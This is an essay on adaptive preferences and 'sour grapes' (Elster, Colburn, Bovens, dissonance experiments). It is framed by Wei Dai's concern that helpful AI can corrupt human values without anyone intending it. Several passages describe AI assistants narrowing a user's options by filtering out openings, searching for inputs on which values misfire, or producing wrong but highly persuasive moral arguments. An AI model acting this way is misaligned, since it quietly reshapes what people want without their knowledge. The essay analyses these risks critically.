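# Adaptive preferences and the corruption of values without a persuader

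## What adaptive preferences are, and why AI raises the question

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because of what is or is not available to them, rather than because of the merits of the options. The standard example is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps for grapes high on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks off saying they were not ripe anyway. Jean de La Fontaine, who retold the story in French verse in the seventeenth century, made the grapes look ripe, with red skins, so the fox has no good evidence for what he says. La Fontaine also ended the poem by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining.

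The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), the title chapter of a book he first published in 1983, used the fable against utilitarianism, specifically the idea that a just arrangement is one that satisfies people's wants. If a rule keeps the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian who counts wants finds no loss, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never get them. The utilitarian is therefore defending the exclusion by citing a want that the exclusion produced. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of justice if circumstances may have settled those wants before anyone chose.

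The objection to adaptive preferences does not apply to everyone who makes the best of things, since most of growing up involves adjusting to circumstances. Elster placed La Fontaine's lines beside the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. He added a remark by the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox would make a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

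A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. A value is a more lasting view of what is worth having or doing, which people use to form their preferences and sometimes to criticise them. A person's option set is what they can choose or achieve at a given time. When it shrinks, people usually change their behaviour at once, but we can learn little about their preferences from that alone. A fox that eats fallen apples because the grapes hang too high may want the grapes as much as ever. Its preference has adapted only if the height of the grapes has made it think less of them, so that it might leave them alone even if they were within reach.

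### Ana

Ana, a hypothetical literary translator, loses her commissions when publishers find that AI translation is cheaper. She takes the work that is available, which is checking machine output for errors. No person or chatbot tries to persuade her that translating was a waste of her talent or that checking is better work. A few years later, when a friend asks whether she misses translating, Ana says sincerely that she never much cared for it and prefers checking. By then she also has an AI assistant that infers what she wants from her choices, ratings and statements. It finds her checking jobs but doesn't show her the occasional opening for a literary translator, because nothing in her record suggests that she would want to see it.

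In AI safety, Ana is called the assistant's principal, meaning the person it acts for and whose values it is meant to serve. It serves her well by the usual measures, since it predicts her choices and she rates it highly.

An outside cause can change what someone wants or does in at least four ways. If a publisher had wanted Ana to give up translating, it could have given her true and relevant reasons (rational persuasion), threatened to blacklist her (coercion), or fed her doubts about her own prose (manipulation). Philosophers dispute the definition of manipulation, but it is roughly influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. All three require a persuader, meaning a person or system that acts in order to change what someone believes, wants or does. Ana's case shows a fourth way, which requires no persuader. Her options changed without any accompanying message, and she had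 a change of heart on her own.

She may have stopped wanting the work because she lost it, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Or years of deadlines and poor pay may have already worn her down, and she could admit it only once the work was gone. Her words and everything the assistant has on file about her fit both explanations. Elster's circle also affects any attempt to judge whether cheap AI translation has harmed translators by surveying what former translators now want. Such a survey may find very little harm because losing the work may have changed what they want.

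### "Human safety problems"

In December 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, published two short posts about what Dai called human safety problems. Dai started from the observation that machine learning systems tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data and to fail on others. Engineers speak of distributional shift when conditions drift away from those of training, and of adversarial examples when someone constructs an input to make the system err. Dai saw no reason why human values would be different. People form their judgements in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random. One of Dai's examples was a computer game that has accidentally evolved seemingly sentient creatures. People have no experience to guide their intuitions about whether the player may shut the game down, or whether it helps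 to save the state first if the player never means to resume it.

Here, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Dai argued that an aligned system could still push its principal out of the familiar band while trying to help. It could give people power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral development could follow. It could create options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of today's games and social media. While trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect search for inputs on which their values misfire. If someone asked it for a moral argument, it could produce one that was wrong and extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technologies would do some of this without AI, but AI would speed up the technologies more than the understanding of how to handle them. Dai treated deliberate corruption,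 in which people use their own AI systems to distort the values of others, as a separate problem.

Ana fits this picture only in part. Most of Dai's examples concern things that AI adds, like power, temptations and arguments, whereas Ana lost something. Her situation is also more familiar than the game, since trades have disappeared before and people have had to accept it. A reader of Elster could have predicted her reaction, so it wasn't random. Her case therefore needs only Dai's more modest claim, that a system can do what people ask of it and change what they value without anyone intending the change. It does not depend on his boldest claim, that human judgement breaks down in unfamiliar conditions.

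Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the writer of a newsletter on alignment research, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong outside current environments. But people can also reason explicitly, and they know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when an input is misleading them. He added that explicit reasoning had already worked in conditions far from those in which humans evolved. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning do check each other, but that the check fails when both err in the same direction, as often happens in motivated cognition, where people reason towards the conclusion they would like. Ana's case favours Dai, at least if she is the fox, because sour grapes looks very much like motivated cognition.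 When Ana asks herself, carefully and honestly, whether she ever liked translating, she may be consulting memories and feelings that have already shifted.

In his newsletter, Shah called the problems real and neglected, but he disagreed about the remedies. Dai had proposed an AI system whose final goal refers to what idealised humans would conclude, for instance people living in a safe, familiar and supportive setting. The system would learn from actual people in the meantime, and could stop relying on them if their values became corrupt. Shah said that in many circumstances he would rather trust real people with something at stake than idealised people reasoning from afar. Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, an approach to training aligned AI, answered that an idealised person could choose to undergo any experience she thought would improve her views. Shah then agreed,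 and said he had misunderstood the purpose of the idealisation. For Ana, the proposal would mean asking what she would want if she had tried both kinds of work and could still choose either, and giving less weight to what she says now.

Christiano's reply to Dai was mostly about priorities. He accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, judged by their own idealised standards, and asked what else the analogy contained. He agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, and much harder than manipulating values. He thought the remaining disagreement was mild and quantitative, about how important and tractable this problem is compared with others. He intended to keep working on intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want, but he also named other things worth doing. These included learning which pressures corrupt human values, and changing institutions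 and the default settings of technologies that might manipulate people. He expected AI systems to do most of this work in the long run, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then.

Another commenter raised a more basic objection by asking how a person's values can be wrong if alignment treats them as the ground truth. Dai had no formal answer but appealed to the intuition that values seem less arbitrary when someone learned them as a child in familiar situations, or when they have a deep philosophical justification, than when a cosmic ray striking the brain caused them. Ana's new preference lies somewhere in between. Its cause is intelligible, but if she is like the fox, that cause is the price of machine translation, which has no bearing on whether translating is a good way to spend a life.

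Christiano came closer to Ana's situation in a later post, *decoupling deliberation from competition*, where he worried about competition as well as persuasion. Competition pushes people to become whoever can win, so two rivals who put off thinking about what they want until the struggle is over will be different people by then. He hoped that aligned AI systems could do the competing while humans deliberated under their protection. In the comments Dai pointed to a cause that requires no rival: technological change can disrupt the norms by which people reason without anyone intending it, as Dai thought cable news and social media had done. Dai thought that failures to deliberate correctly would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that a tenth would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and a further tenth to harder ones. Neither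 had data, and their guesses cover bad deliberation of every kind, so they don't indicate how common cases like Ana's might be. In November 2025 Dai still listed human-AI safety in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a catalogue of risks that someone may need to make clearer to researchers, company leaders and policymakers.

### Is it corruption, and would anyone notice?

Value corruption is a change in a person's values that, by some stated standard, makes them a worse guide to how that person should be served. Whether Ana's change qualifies therefore depends on the standard. Nothing has gone wrong if the standard is what she wants now, but if it is what she wanted before the commissions dried up, almost any change of mind would count as damage. An assistant that held to those earlier wants would keep sending her translation work she no longer cares to do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving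 Social Norms* (2026) describes what could happen if many people lived under that policy. Systems that tie users to their historical preferences fall steadily out of step with a changing environment, and the feedback can slow the evolution of values across a whole society. A defensible standard therefore can't simply be what Ana wanted at some chosen date.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. It concludes that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, the definition cannot separate systems that respect human agency from systems that win compliance "by shaping what humans come to want". One could test for the shaping itself by searching what a system does and says for pressure, deceit or an effort to steer. In Ana's case the search would probably find nothing, because the translation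 software translated books and the assistant recorded what she liked and found her more of it.

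## How preferences shift when an option is out of reach

Elster described the mechanism in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). He wrote that wanting a great many things one cannot possibly have is very hard to live with. A person in that state can find relief by getting the things or by ceasing to want them. The fox has tried to get the grapes and failed. Elster attributed the change in desire that follows to a drive, meaning a push towards relief that the person doesn't choose and usually doesn't notice. His model was the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the way people ease the discomfort of clashing thoughts. The fox's desire for the grapes clashes with his knowledge that he will never reach them.

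In sour grapes, people usually think less of the option they can't have, and their opinion of the other options doesn't change. Elster imagined a man in a less than perfect marriage, who could either dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down or cultivate his wife's good points. Either would make him less frustrated, but only the second would give him more to enjoy.

It also tends to overshoot, so that people end up meeker than their situation requires. Elster took this point from the historian Paul Veyne, who had studied authority in Classical Antiquity. People who must submit to a ruler may not only stop hoping for anything else but also glorify him. Elster thought this happens partly because people misjudge their odds. Where few people rise in society, people tend to expect that nobody will, and they adapt to a world more closed than the real one. Ana could make the same mistake.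 Openings for a literary translator still come up occasionally, but if she never hears of any, she will adapt to there being none.

The philosopher Hugh Breakey offered a different explanation in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. He suggested that people work up a dislike of what they can't have, and get into the habit of listing its defects whenever they think of it, while still wanting it. This would explain why the reaction is stronger than it needs to be, and why people drop it so quickly when the lover or the promotion becomes available after all. If Breakey is right, some preferences that seem to have changed are only hidden by scorn, and Ana would quickly change her mind if she were offered a good novel to translate.

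### Changing the belief or changing the desire

The fable is a slightly awkward illustration because the fox makes a claim about the fruit. If he is wrong that the grapes are sour, he has a false belief, but he could still want sweet grapes as much as ever. Elster distinguished changes in belief from changes in preference. Wishful thinking and rationalisation alter how a person sees the situation, while adaptive preference formation alters how he evaluates it. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about the situation. If he decides that the top job is not worth having, his preference has changed. He might also rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a humbler job allows, which Elster counted as character planning.

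Giving the fox a grape is one way to test whether his belief or his desire has changed. If he has only come to believe that the grapes are sour, a sweet one will correct him and he will want the rest. If his desire has changed, he can agree that the grape is sweet and still not want another. Similarly, if Ana has come to believe that readers can't tell a good translation from a bad one, evidence about readers could change her mind. But if she simply prefers checking, there may be no fact she has missed.

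In practice, changes in what people want are hard to separate from changes in what they expect, as Elster showed with a finding from *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the US armed forces. People were more frustrated with the promotion system in services where the chances of promotion were good than in those where they were poor. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotion gave everyone excessive hopes. Elster suggested that sour grapes could also explain the result. People had stopped wanting promotion where it was rare, and had started to want it again where it was common and reasonably fair. He admitted that he had no simple way to distinguish frustration caused by excessive hopes from frustration caused by renewed desire, because the desire to get ahead and the belief that one will strengthen each other.

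### Learning, precommitment, forbidden fruit and planning

A change of taste that follows a change of circumstances isn't always sour grapes. Elster discussed a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but prefers to stay in the countryside. Moving him to the city seems to reduce his welfare. The economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that the man's reluctance might not last, since people's tastes in places and ways of life mostly come from past experience. Elster asked whether a labourer who came to prefer the city would have learned what city life is like, or resigned himself to it and got used to it.

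Elster proposed to tell learning from habituation by imagining that the labourer returns to the farm. He will keep what he has learned, but if he had only got used to the city, he will get used to the farm again and prefer that. The test is rough, as Elster knew, because addictions are also hard to reverse and learning can be undone. It still helps with Ana, who has done both kinds of work and could claim to speak from experience. If she had learned from the deadlines and the pay that translating didn't suit her, a year of steady commissions would presumably remind her why. If the same year made her prefer translating again, her liking for checking was probably adaptation.

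In precommitment, a person deliberately restricts her own options because of something she already wants. Some couples marry to make it harder to leave on a whim. Others refuse to marry because they want to be certain that they are together out of love and haven't just adapted to having no way out. Elster doubted that anyone could guard against both dangers at once. He also noticed that a restriction can outlast the reason for it, so that people still want what they wanted at first, but only because they closed off everything else.

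Some people react to a missing option in the opposite way, preferring London while they live in Paris and Paris once they have moved to London. Elster called such preferences counter-adaptive, and they can ruin a person. In an example that goes back to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, someone owns two goods in the amounts (1/2, 3/2) and accepts any exchange that brings more of whichever good he has less of. He moves to (3/4, 1/2), then to (1/4, 3/4), then to (3/8, 1/4). Each exchange looks like an improvement to him, but every two exchanges halve everything he owns. Curing him would make him freer and better off, but it is less clear that curing someone of sour grapes would help her, because she may start to miss what she can't have.

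Character planning is the hardest to separate from sour grapes, since both start from a tension between wants and options and end with the two fitting together. The planner sees that he is frustrated, understands why and sets out to change what he wants. He acts on a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire. Because he does this deliberately, he can aim for an exact fit or leave a few things slightly out of reach, which Elster recommended because he thought happiness needs some restlessness. Elster also expected planners to learn to love what they have, and sour grapes to produce contempt for what is missing. But these are only tendencies, and he wrote that one generally has to look at how the want came about.

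### Rulers who gain from resignation

Manipulation can also leave people content with very little, usually to someone else's benefit. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power might be to make others want what one wants them to want. Elster thought this confused the claim that rulers deliberately make their subjects content with the claim that the contentment is merely convenient for the rulers.

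Following Veyne, Elster found it implausible that rulers deliberately induce resignation in their subjects. The way rulers behave can give subjects beliefs and values that serve the rulers' interests, but only as long as the rulers aren't trying to achieve this. He classed the subjects' state of mind as essentially a by-product, like sleep, which is hard to reach by trying. Elster held that subjects adapt because they find frustration intolerable, not because their resignation protects rulers from the danger that frustrated subjects would pose.

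Gaining from someone's change of heart is poor evidence of having caused it on purpose. Publishers gain if former translators enjoy checking machine output, since people who enjoy their work are less likely to hold out for better pay. An investigator who asked who profits from Ana's new preference would soon arrive at the publishers, but they only stopped commissioning translations to save money. Someone may still be answerable for the loss. Elster added that oppressed people may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression without having invented the oppression itself.

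Elster's claim that rulers cannot do this deliberately is harder to accept as a general rule, because advertisers try to create wants and sometimes succeed. But the argument about Ana depends only on the weaker claim that adaptation can happen without anyone trying to cause it, and Elster's mechanism shows how it could.

### Autonomy as whatever is left over

Elster objected to adaptive preferences because they lack autonomy, and he gave autonomy a lot of weight. He asked whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British, given some assumed facts. Before it, people's wants were modest and mostly satisfied. Afterwards they had more, but their wants had grown faster than their means, so total satisfaction was lower. None of them would now go back. A utilitarian who knows only how people rank the alternatives can't say anything useful, because people preferred the old life when they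 lived it and prefer the new one now. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction has to recommend the old life. Elster thought this was wrong, at least for the early stages of industrialisation, because the frustration came with a release from adaptive preferences, and he held that a small loss of welfare doesn't always outweigh a large gain in autonomy.

Elster also tentatively suggested a formal condition that autonomous preferences should meet. If P1 and P2 are a person's strict preferences under two option sets, there should be no pair x and y such that x P1 y and y P2 x. When the options change, a strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but no strict preference should reverse. A fox who preferred raspberries to strawberries has no reason to prefer strawberries after he walks away from the grapes. Elster's grim example is a free man who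 would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, would rather be a guard than a free civilian.

Ana fails this condition because she preferred translating to checking when she had commissions, and now she prefers checking to translating. She would have passed if she had become indifferent between them. But a translator who had learned that translating was bad for her would show the same reversal, so failing the condition is only a reason to suspect that a preference is adaptive.

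Elster did not have a definition of autonomy. In a later essay, *The Market and the Forum*, he described autonomous preferences as those that irrelevant causal processes have not shaped, but immediately called this explanation unhelpful. He instead listed such processes, including adaptation to what is possible, conformity to what others do, and the obsession with novelty. In all of them, he wrote, the source of the change lies outside the person. This seems to conflict with his 1982 essay, which distinguished sour grapes from manipulation on the grounds that sour grapes comes from within. Perhaps he meant that the occasion is external and the drive internal, in which case a definition of autonomy would have to specify which of these matters.

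The philosopher Ben Colburn argued in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) that this gap undermines Elster's case. Elster had treated autonomy as whatever remains of our desires after we discard those with a bad origin. But we need to know what autonomy is to know which origins are bad, so his account is circular and can't explain why the fox has done worse than the Stoic.

Colburn also found that Elster distinguished sour grapes from character planning in several different ways. In one passage, he described sour grapes as a purely causal process and planning as something a person engineers. But planning has causes too, unless the planner can step outside the physical world, which Elster never argued.

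Elster also said that sour grapes happens behind a person's back, which suggests that the problem is a lack of awareness. Colburn objected that people rarely decide to want food or cultivate a desire for sleep. If unconscious origins made a preference suspect, nearly all desires for food and sleep would be a problem for autonomy.

The remaining proposal was that drives produce sour grapes, whereas higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences, guide character planning. Colburn challenged this with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband wants all her desires to be obedient ones, and this higher-order preference leads her to unknowingly suppress her reluctance to wash the dishes. Elster's rule would count this as character planning, but she has planned nothing. She may even want to be obedient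 because a chauvinistic society offers so little to independent-minded women, in which case the higher-order preference is itself an adaptation. Colburn added the case of someone constantly and powerfully hungry who deliberately teaches herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more of it. The rule would count this as sour grapes because a drive has shaped her tastes, even though she knows what she is doing and why.

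The cases show that Elster's three ways of distinguishing planning from sour grapes are not equivalent. The obedient wife's case counts as planning if judged by higher-order preferences, but as sour grapes if judged by awareness. The hungry woman's case counts as sour grapes by the first criterion and planning by the second.

### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn's repair starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. People can be autonomous without having reflected on their values, as long as they would endorse those values if they did reflect. Their reflection must also be independent, meaning free of influences that would stop us from saying that they decided for themselves. A geneticist who never consciously weighed curing cancer against a career as a pianist can still be autonomous.

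According to Colburn, independence fails when a preference has a covert explanation, one that would stop being the true explanation once the person knew of it. He uses an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. During a film, a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream, too briefly to notice, and in the interval people in the audience want ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is nice, but an observer can see that they want it because of the frames.

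If the manager then tells them, the desire doesn't have to go away. Some may decide that ice cream is a good idea anyway and want it for their own reasons. Others may disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving. Either way, they no longer have a sincere, unquestioned preference that the frames alone can explain. The technique itself can be public knowledge, as long as the fact that it explains this person's preference stays hidden.

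The fox fits the same pattern. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, while we say it is because he can't reach them. If he realised that he thought them sour only because they were too high, he could no longer use their sourness to explain his lack of interest. Someone who plans her character can state the full explanation of her preferences and still keep them. Colburn's account also deals with hunger, because a person can learn how an empty stomach causes hunger and remain just as hungry for the same reason.

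Somebody hides the frames in the cinema, whereas in the fable something is hidden without anyone hiding it. Colburn's definition mentions only a person, a preference and an explanation, so it doesn't require an influencer, although the phrase he often used, "covert influence", suggests one. The definition applies to a vine as easily as to a cinema manager, and it would apply to the price of machine translation. If Colburn is right, Ana's autonomy could suffer in the same way as the cinema audience's, although no one has tried to influence what she wants.

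Colburn's argument about the fox works better for a false belief than for a lost appetite. The fox can't keep believing that the grapes are sour once he sees where the belief came from. But a fox who had stopped wanting grapes could learn that their height was the reason and not mind. Breakey described many ordinary changes of this sort, such as getting over a former lover. A desire that only makes someone miserable may fade with hardly any reflection, and she may later be glad to understand why. Colburn held that adaptive preference formation is always covert, but these cases suggest that it sometimes isn't.

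### Telling Ana

Suppose a friend gives Ana good evidence about why she prefers checking. If the deadlines and the pay had worn her down, she can accept that explanation without changing her preference or her reason for it. The explanation was never covert, even if it hadn't occurred to her. So Colburn's test can in principle distinguish between the two explanations of Ana's preference, even though both fit her words and her record.

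If she is like the fox, the news is more awkward. She has been saying that she never much cared for translating, and now she learns that she thinks so because the work disappeared. She might start to miss it, or she might still prefer checking because the hours are regular and nobody rings her on a Sunday about a late manuscript. Colburn would treat the second outcome like the cinema case, because her earlier preference had a covert explanation and her current one rests on reasons she can name.

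Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denied that Colburn had shown anything wrong even with the earlier preference. A person may acquire a preference for one reason and keep it for another, and neither cause is the same as what justifies it. A filmgoer may want ice cream because of the frames and still have an excellent reason to eat some. Bruckner thought Colburn was sympathetic to adding a further condition, that the preference is defective only if the person would repudiate it. Bruckner wanted the person to reflect on how the preference arose as well as on what it is a preference for.

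The extra condition seems sensible. Breakey described Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now an adult, free of her parents, and loves the game. Taking tennis away from her because of how she started would harm her a second time. If Ana understands exactly what happened to her and still wants to check machine output, there is a similar case for letting her do it.

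If Ana disowns her preference after learning what explains it, that is strong evidence that she had adapted in the way Elster feared. Keeping it is weaker evidence that she hadn't, because although she may have good reasons, her standards for judging reasons may have adapted too. Friedman's obedient wife could learn everything about how she came to value obedience and still call it a virtue.

### Whether the preferences still fit together

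Luc Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. According to Colburn, the proposal distinguishes tokens, which are particular things such as this bunch of grapes, from types, which are kinds of thing such as ripe grapes. In sour grapes, a person revises his ranking of the token without any reasoning about the type. The fox turns against this bunch while his general views about grapes stay the same, so nothing supports his new preference. Character planning takes more work because the planner can also revise the reasons behind the ranking.

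*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), which draws on Bovens, illustrates the fault with a choice between two cars. One uses less fuel and the other has a more elegant interior. The buyer has a long commute, so she cares more about fuel economy. Then the economical car becomes unavailable. She may sensibly buy the other one, since what she can get is a fair consideration in deciding what to do. But she can't sensibly conclude that fuel economy matters less than she thought, because the commute that made it important is as long as ever.

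Ana used to think that good work leaves room for her own judgement about a sentence. Suppose she still says so when she gives her niece career advice, yet ranks checking above translating in her own case. Unless she can point to something else that outweighs room for judgement, her preferences no longer fit together. Losing the commissions gave her a reason to accept checking jobs, but not to think translating a worse way to spend a day. Bovens's test has the advantage that one could notice the misfit from what she says now, whereas Colburn's requires the true explanation of how she came to prefer checking.

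David Zimmerman, another philosopher, objected that by concentrating on the content of the preferences people end up with, Bovens had overlooked important variants of adaptation. Colburn set the proposal aside for the same reasons. One of Zimmerman's foxes comes to believe that all vermilion grapes are sour. This general view supports his contempt for the bunch on the vine, but it is just as much a product of frustration. In the same way, Ana might come to think that room for judgement is overrated in any job, and tell her niece so. She would do better on a test of coherence the more thoroughly she had adapted.

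The argument about the cars also applies to a thorough adapter, because losing an option is no better a reason to change one's general standards than to change one's view of a single car. But to apply it to Ana, we would have to know that losing the commissions changed her standards. That requires knowing about her past, so the argument no longer has the advantage of needing only her present opinions.

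Zimmerman also worried about people who consciously get rid of their desires because their options are dreadful. He called this self-abnegation and thought that Elster had no way to distinguish it from healthy character planning. Ana could work out that caring about translation only hurts, and train herself to stop. Nothing about this would be covert, since she could explain it to anyone who asked, and her preferences might be perfectly coherent. Colburn answered that planning supports autonomy only if the person would, on reflection, approve of the character she is aiming for. Ana might well approve, given the options she had left. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong will have to look beyond how her mind works, to what a good life requires or whether she should have faced that choice.

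## Experiments on whether people stop wanting what they cannot have

Elster based his account of sour grapes on fables, ancient history and a survey of soldiers. None of these can show that losing an option makes people want it less, because people who lose options often differ in other ways from people who don't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who loses an option. Psychologists have run experiments on such changes in preference since the 1950s, mostly to test Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which Elster used as his model for the mechanism behind sour grapes.

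### Choosing between two posters

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment in 1956. In this design, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. On average, they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dissonance theorists explain that turning down something attractive is uncomfortable, and that people can relieve the discomfort by thinking less of what they rejected. Researchers have since found the same pattern with posters, jobs and smells, and in people with amnesia, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

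Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) proved that the pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. The proof assumes only that ratings reflect what people like, that ratings are slightly inaccurate, and that choices reflect what people like at least partly. A choice therefore provides information about preferences that the first ratings missed. Because the researcher uses that choice to label one item "chosen" and the other "rejected", the second ratings will tend to favour the chosen item whether or not choosing had any effect.

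Suppose that 100 people each rate posters A and B 7 out of 10, but these first ratings are all off by a point. Half of the people would accurately rate A 8 and B 6, and the other half the reverse. If everyone picks the poster she likes more, the second ratings will average 8 for the chosen posters and 6 for the rejected ones. A two-point gap therefore appears after the choice, although no one has changed her mind. If only three-quarters of them pick the poster they like more, the averages are 7.5 and 6.5, and the gap disappears only if people choose at random.

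Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom on children and monkeys. Each child chose between two of three stickers she seemed to like equally, then between the one she had rejected and the third. Children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the experimenters took anything below 50% as a sign that rejecting it had made them like it less. But children whose tastes stayed fixed should also pick it only about a third of the time. If a child prefers sticker A to sticker B, there are three ways she could rank A, B and the third sticker, C, and only one of them puts B above C.

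Chen and Risen then asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice, and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students made this choice before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design. The others made it afterward, when it could no longer affect that ranking. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and by 1.75 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. About four-fifths of the apparent effect therefore also appeared in students who had not yet made the choice.

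These students had made a dozen choices and expected to get only one of the posters, so perhaps they had little to feel uneasy about. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen told 100 students that they would definitely get the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came first and by 0.94 when it came last. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it suggested that choosing might affect preferences.

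Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated a version of the classic experiment in which participants' preferences never changed. The results still showed an apparent change in preferences, which was large when the choice was difficult and almost vanished when it was easy. Dissonance theorists had predicted this pattern, since an easy choice gives people little to regret, and they had counted the many experiments that found it as support for their theory. But fixed preferences and inaccurate ratings would have produced the same pattern in those experiments.

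One way to fix the design is to ensure that people's choices can't reflect their tastes. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which Izuma and Murayama reviewed, participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown nonsense letters. Participants later rated the destinations they believed they had picked higher. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used a method called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly hands people the option they turned down and many don't notice. Faces that participants had at first rejected became more attractive to them, and they chose those faces more often the second time.

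Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d, a difference expressed in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and got 0.26, while an earlier review of the older studies had found 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided Chen and Risen's problem, with 2,191 participants in total, and got 0.40. They found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies.

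So choosing changes what people say they like, though less than psychologists used to think. It is less clear that this helps explain the fox, who never had a choice. In Sharot's experiment, ratings did not change when a computer picked the destination. People may adjust their tastes to justify their own decisions, but not in response to losses that someone else imposes. Ana, for example, decided to take checking jobs, but she didn't decide that publishers should stop paying for translations.

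### Arguing for higher fees

Another standard dissonance experiment asks students to write in favour of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Dissonance theorists expect students who feel free to refuse to become more favourable to the policy, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. In a 1983 version by Croyle and Cooper, with ten people in each condition, the effect size was very large, at 2.40.

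In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 recruits. Students who were reminded that they could refuse to write in favour of a fee increase felt freer than students who were simply told to write (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale). But the two groups' attitudes to the increase were practically the same (d = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04), and both opposed it less than students who had written about something neutral. Perhaps spending five minutes looking for good arguments makes a fee increase seem more reasonable, which would be self-persuasion and need not involve dissonance.

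Critics pointed out that even the instructed students felt moderately free, so they might have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that participants in the same condition of nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer, and that researchers had still read those results as support for the theory. They did not think they had refuted dissonance theory, since they had tested only one procedure. But many of the earlier experiments they list had only ten or twenty people per condition, which is too few to measure an effect of ordinary size.

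Elster's model now looks weaker than it did when he borrowed it. But his own claim was narrower. It concerned only the frustration of wanting what one can't have, so an experimenter has to take something away to test it.

### When a limit is certain and when it isn't

Taking something away can also make people want it more. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and others, participants rated a record more highly after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift. Psychologists call this reactance, and it resembles Elster's discussion of forbidden fruit. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons argued in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that people resist a restriction that might not take effect but come to accept one that is certain.

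In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce the limits, and others that it would do so only if a vote passed, which was likely. Compared with students who had read only about the experts, those told the change was definite liked the lower limits more. Those told about the vote liked them less, although this difference was again just short of significance. Both effects came from frequent drivers, and neither appeared among students who seldom drove and so had little to lose.

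The students may have taken a definite law as a sign that everyone agreed with it. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving, and told half of them that the ban was in India. Readers could infer just as much about public opinion from an Indian ban, but it would not restrict them. When the ban was certain, people who expected it at home cared less about being able to use a phone while driving than those who read about India. When the ban was only likely, the people who expected it at home cared more, even if the chance of officials voting it down was quite small.

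It makes sense that certainty should matter, because valuing a freedom helps someone defend it while she might still keep it, but only makes her unhappy once it has definitely gone. Permanence should matter for the same reason, since people can wait out a temporary ban. Laurin and colleagues defined an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent, but their experiments varied only how certain it was. For permanence they relied on earlier research in which people justified acts they couldn't undo and social arrangements that seemed unlikely to change. They also suggested that citizens may stop making excuses for a regime when they see similar ones fall, and that this might explain the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East.

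Both experiments had small groups, with about 25 people in each condition of the first and 32 in the second, and everyone answered right after reading about the law. If the results apply more widely, Ana might keep her old ambition, or even feel it more strongly, after hearing about the occasional openings for literary translators.

An outcome may not have to be certain before people adjust their preferences to it, though. For *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people before the 2000 US presidential election and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. People with a stake in the result found a candidate's victory more desirable the more likely it looked. Perhaps likelihood was enough here because an election result, unlike a phone ban, doesn't directly forbid voters anything.

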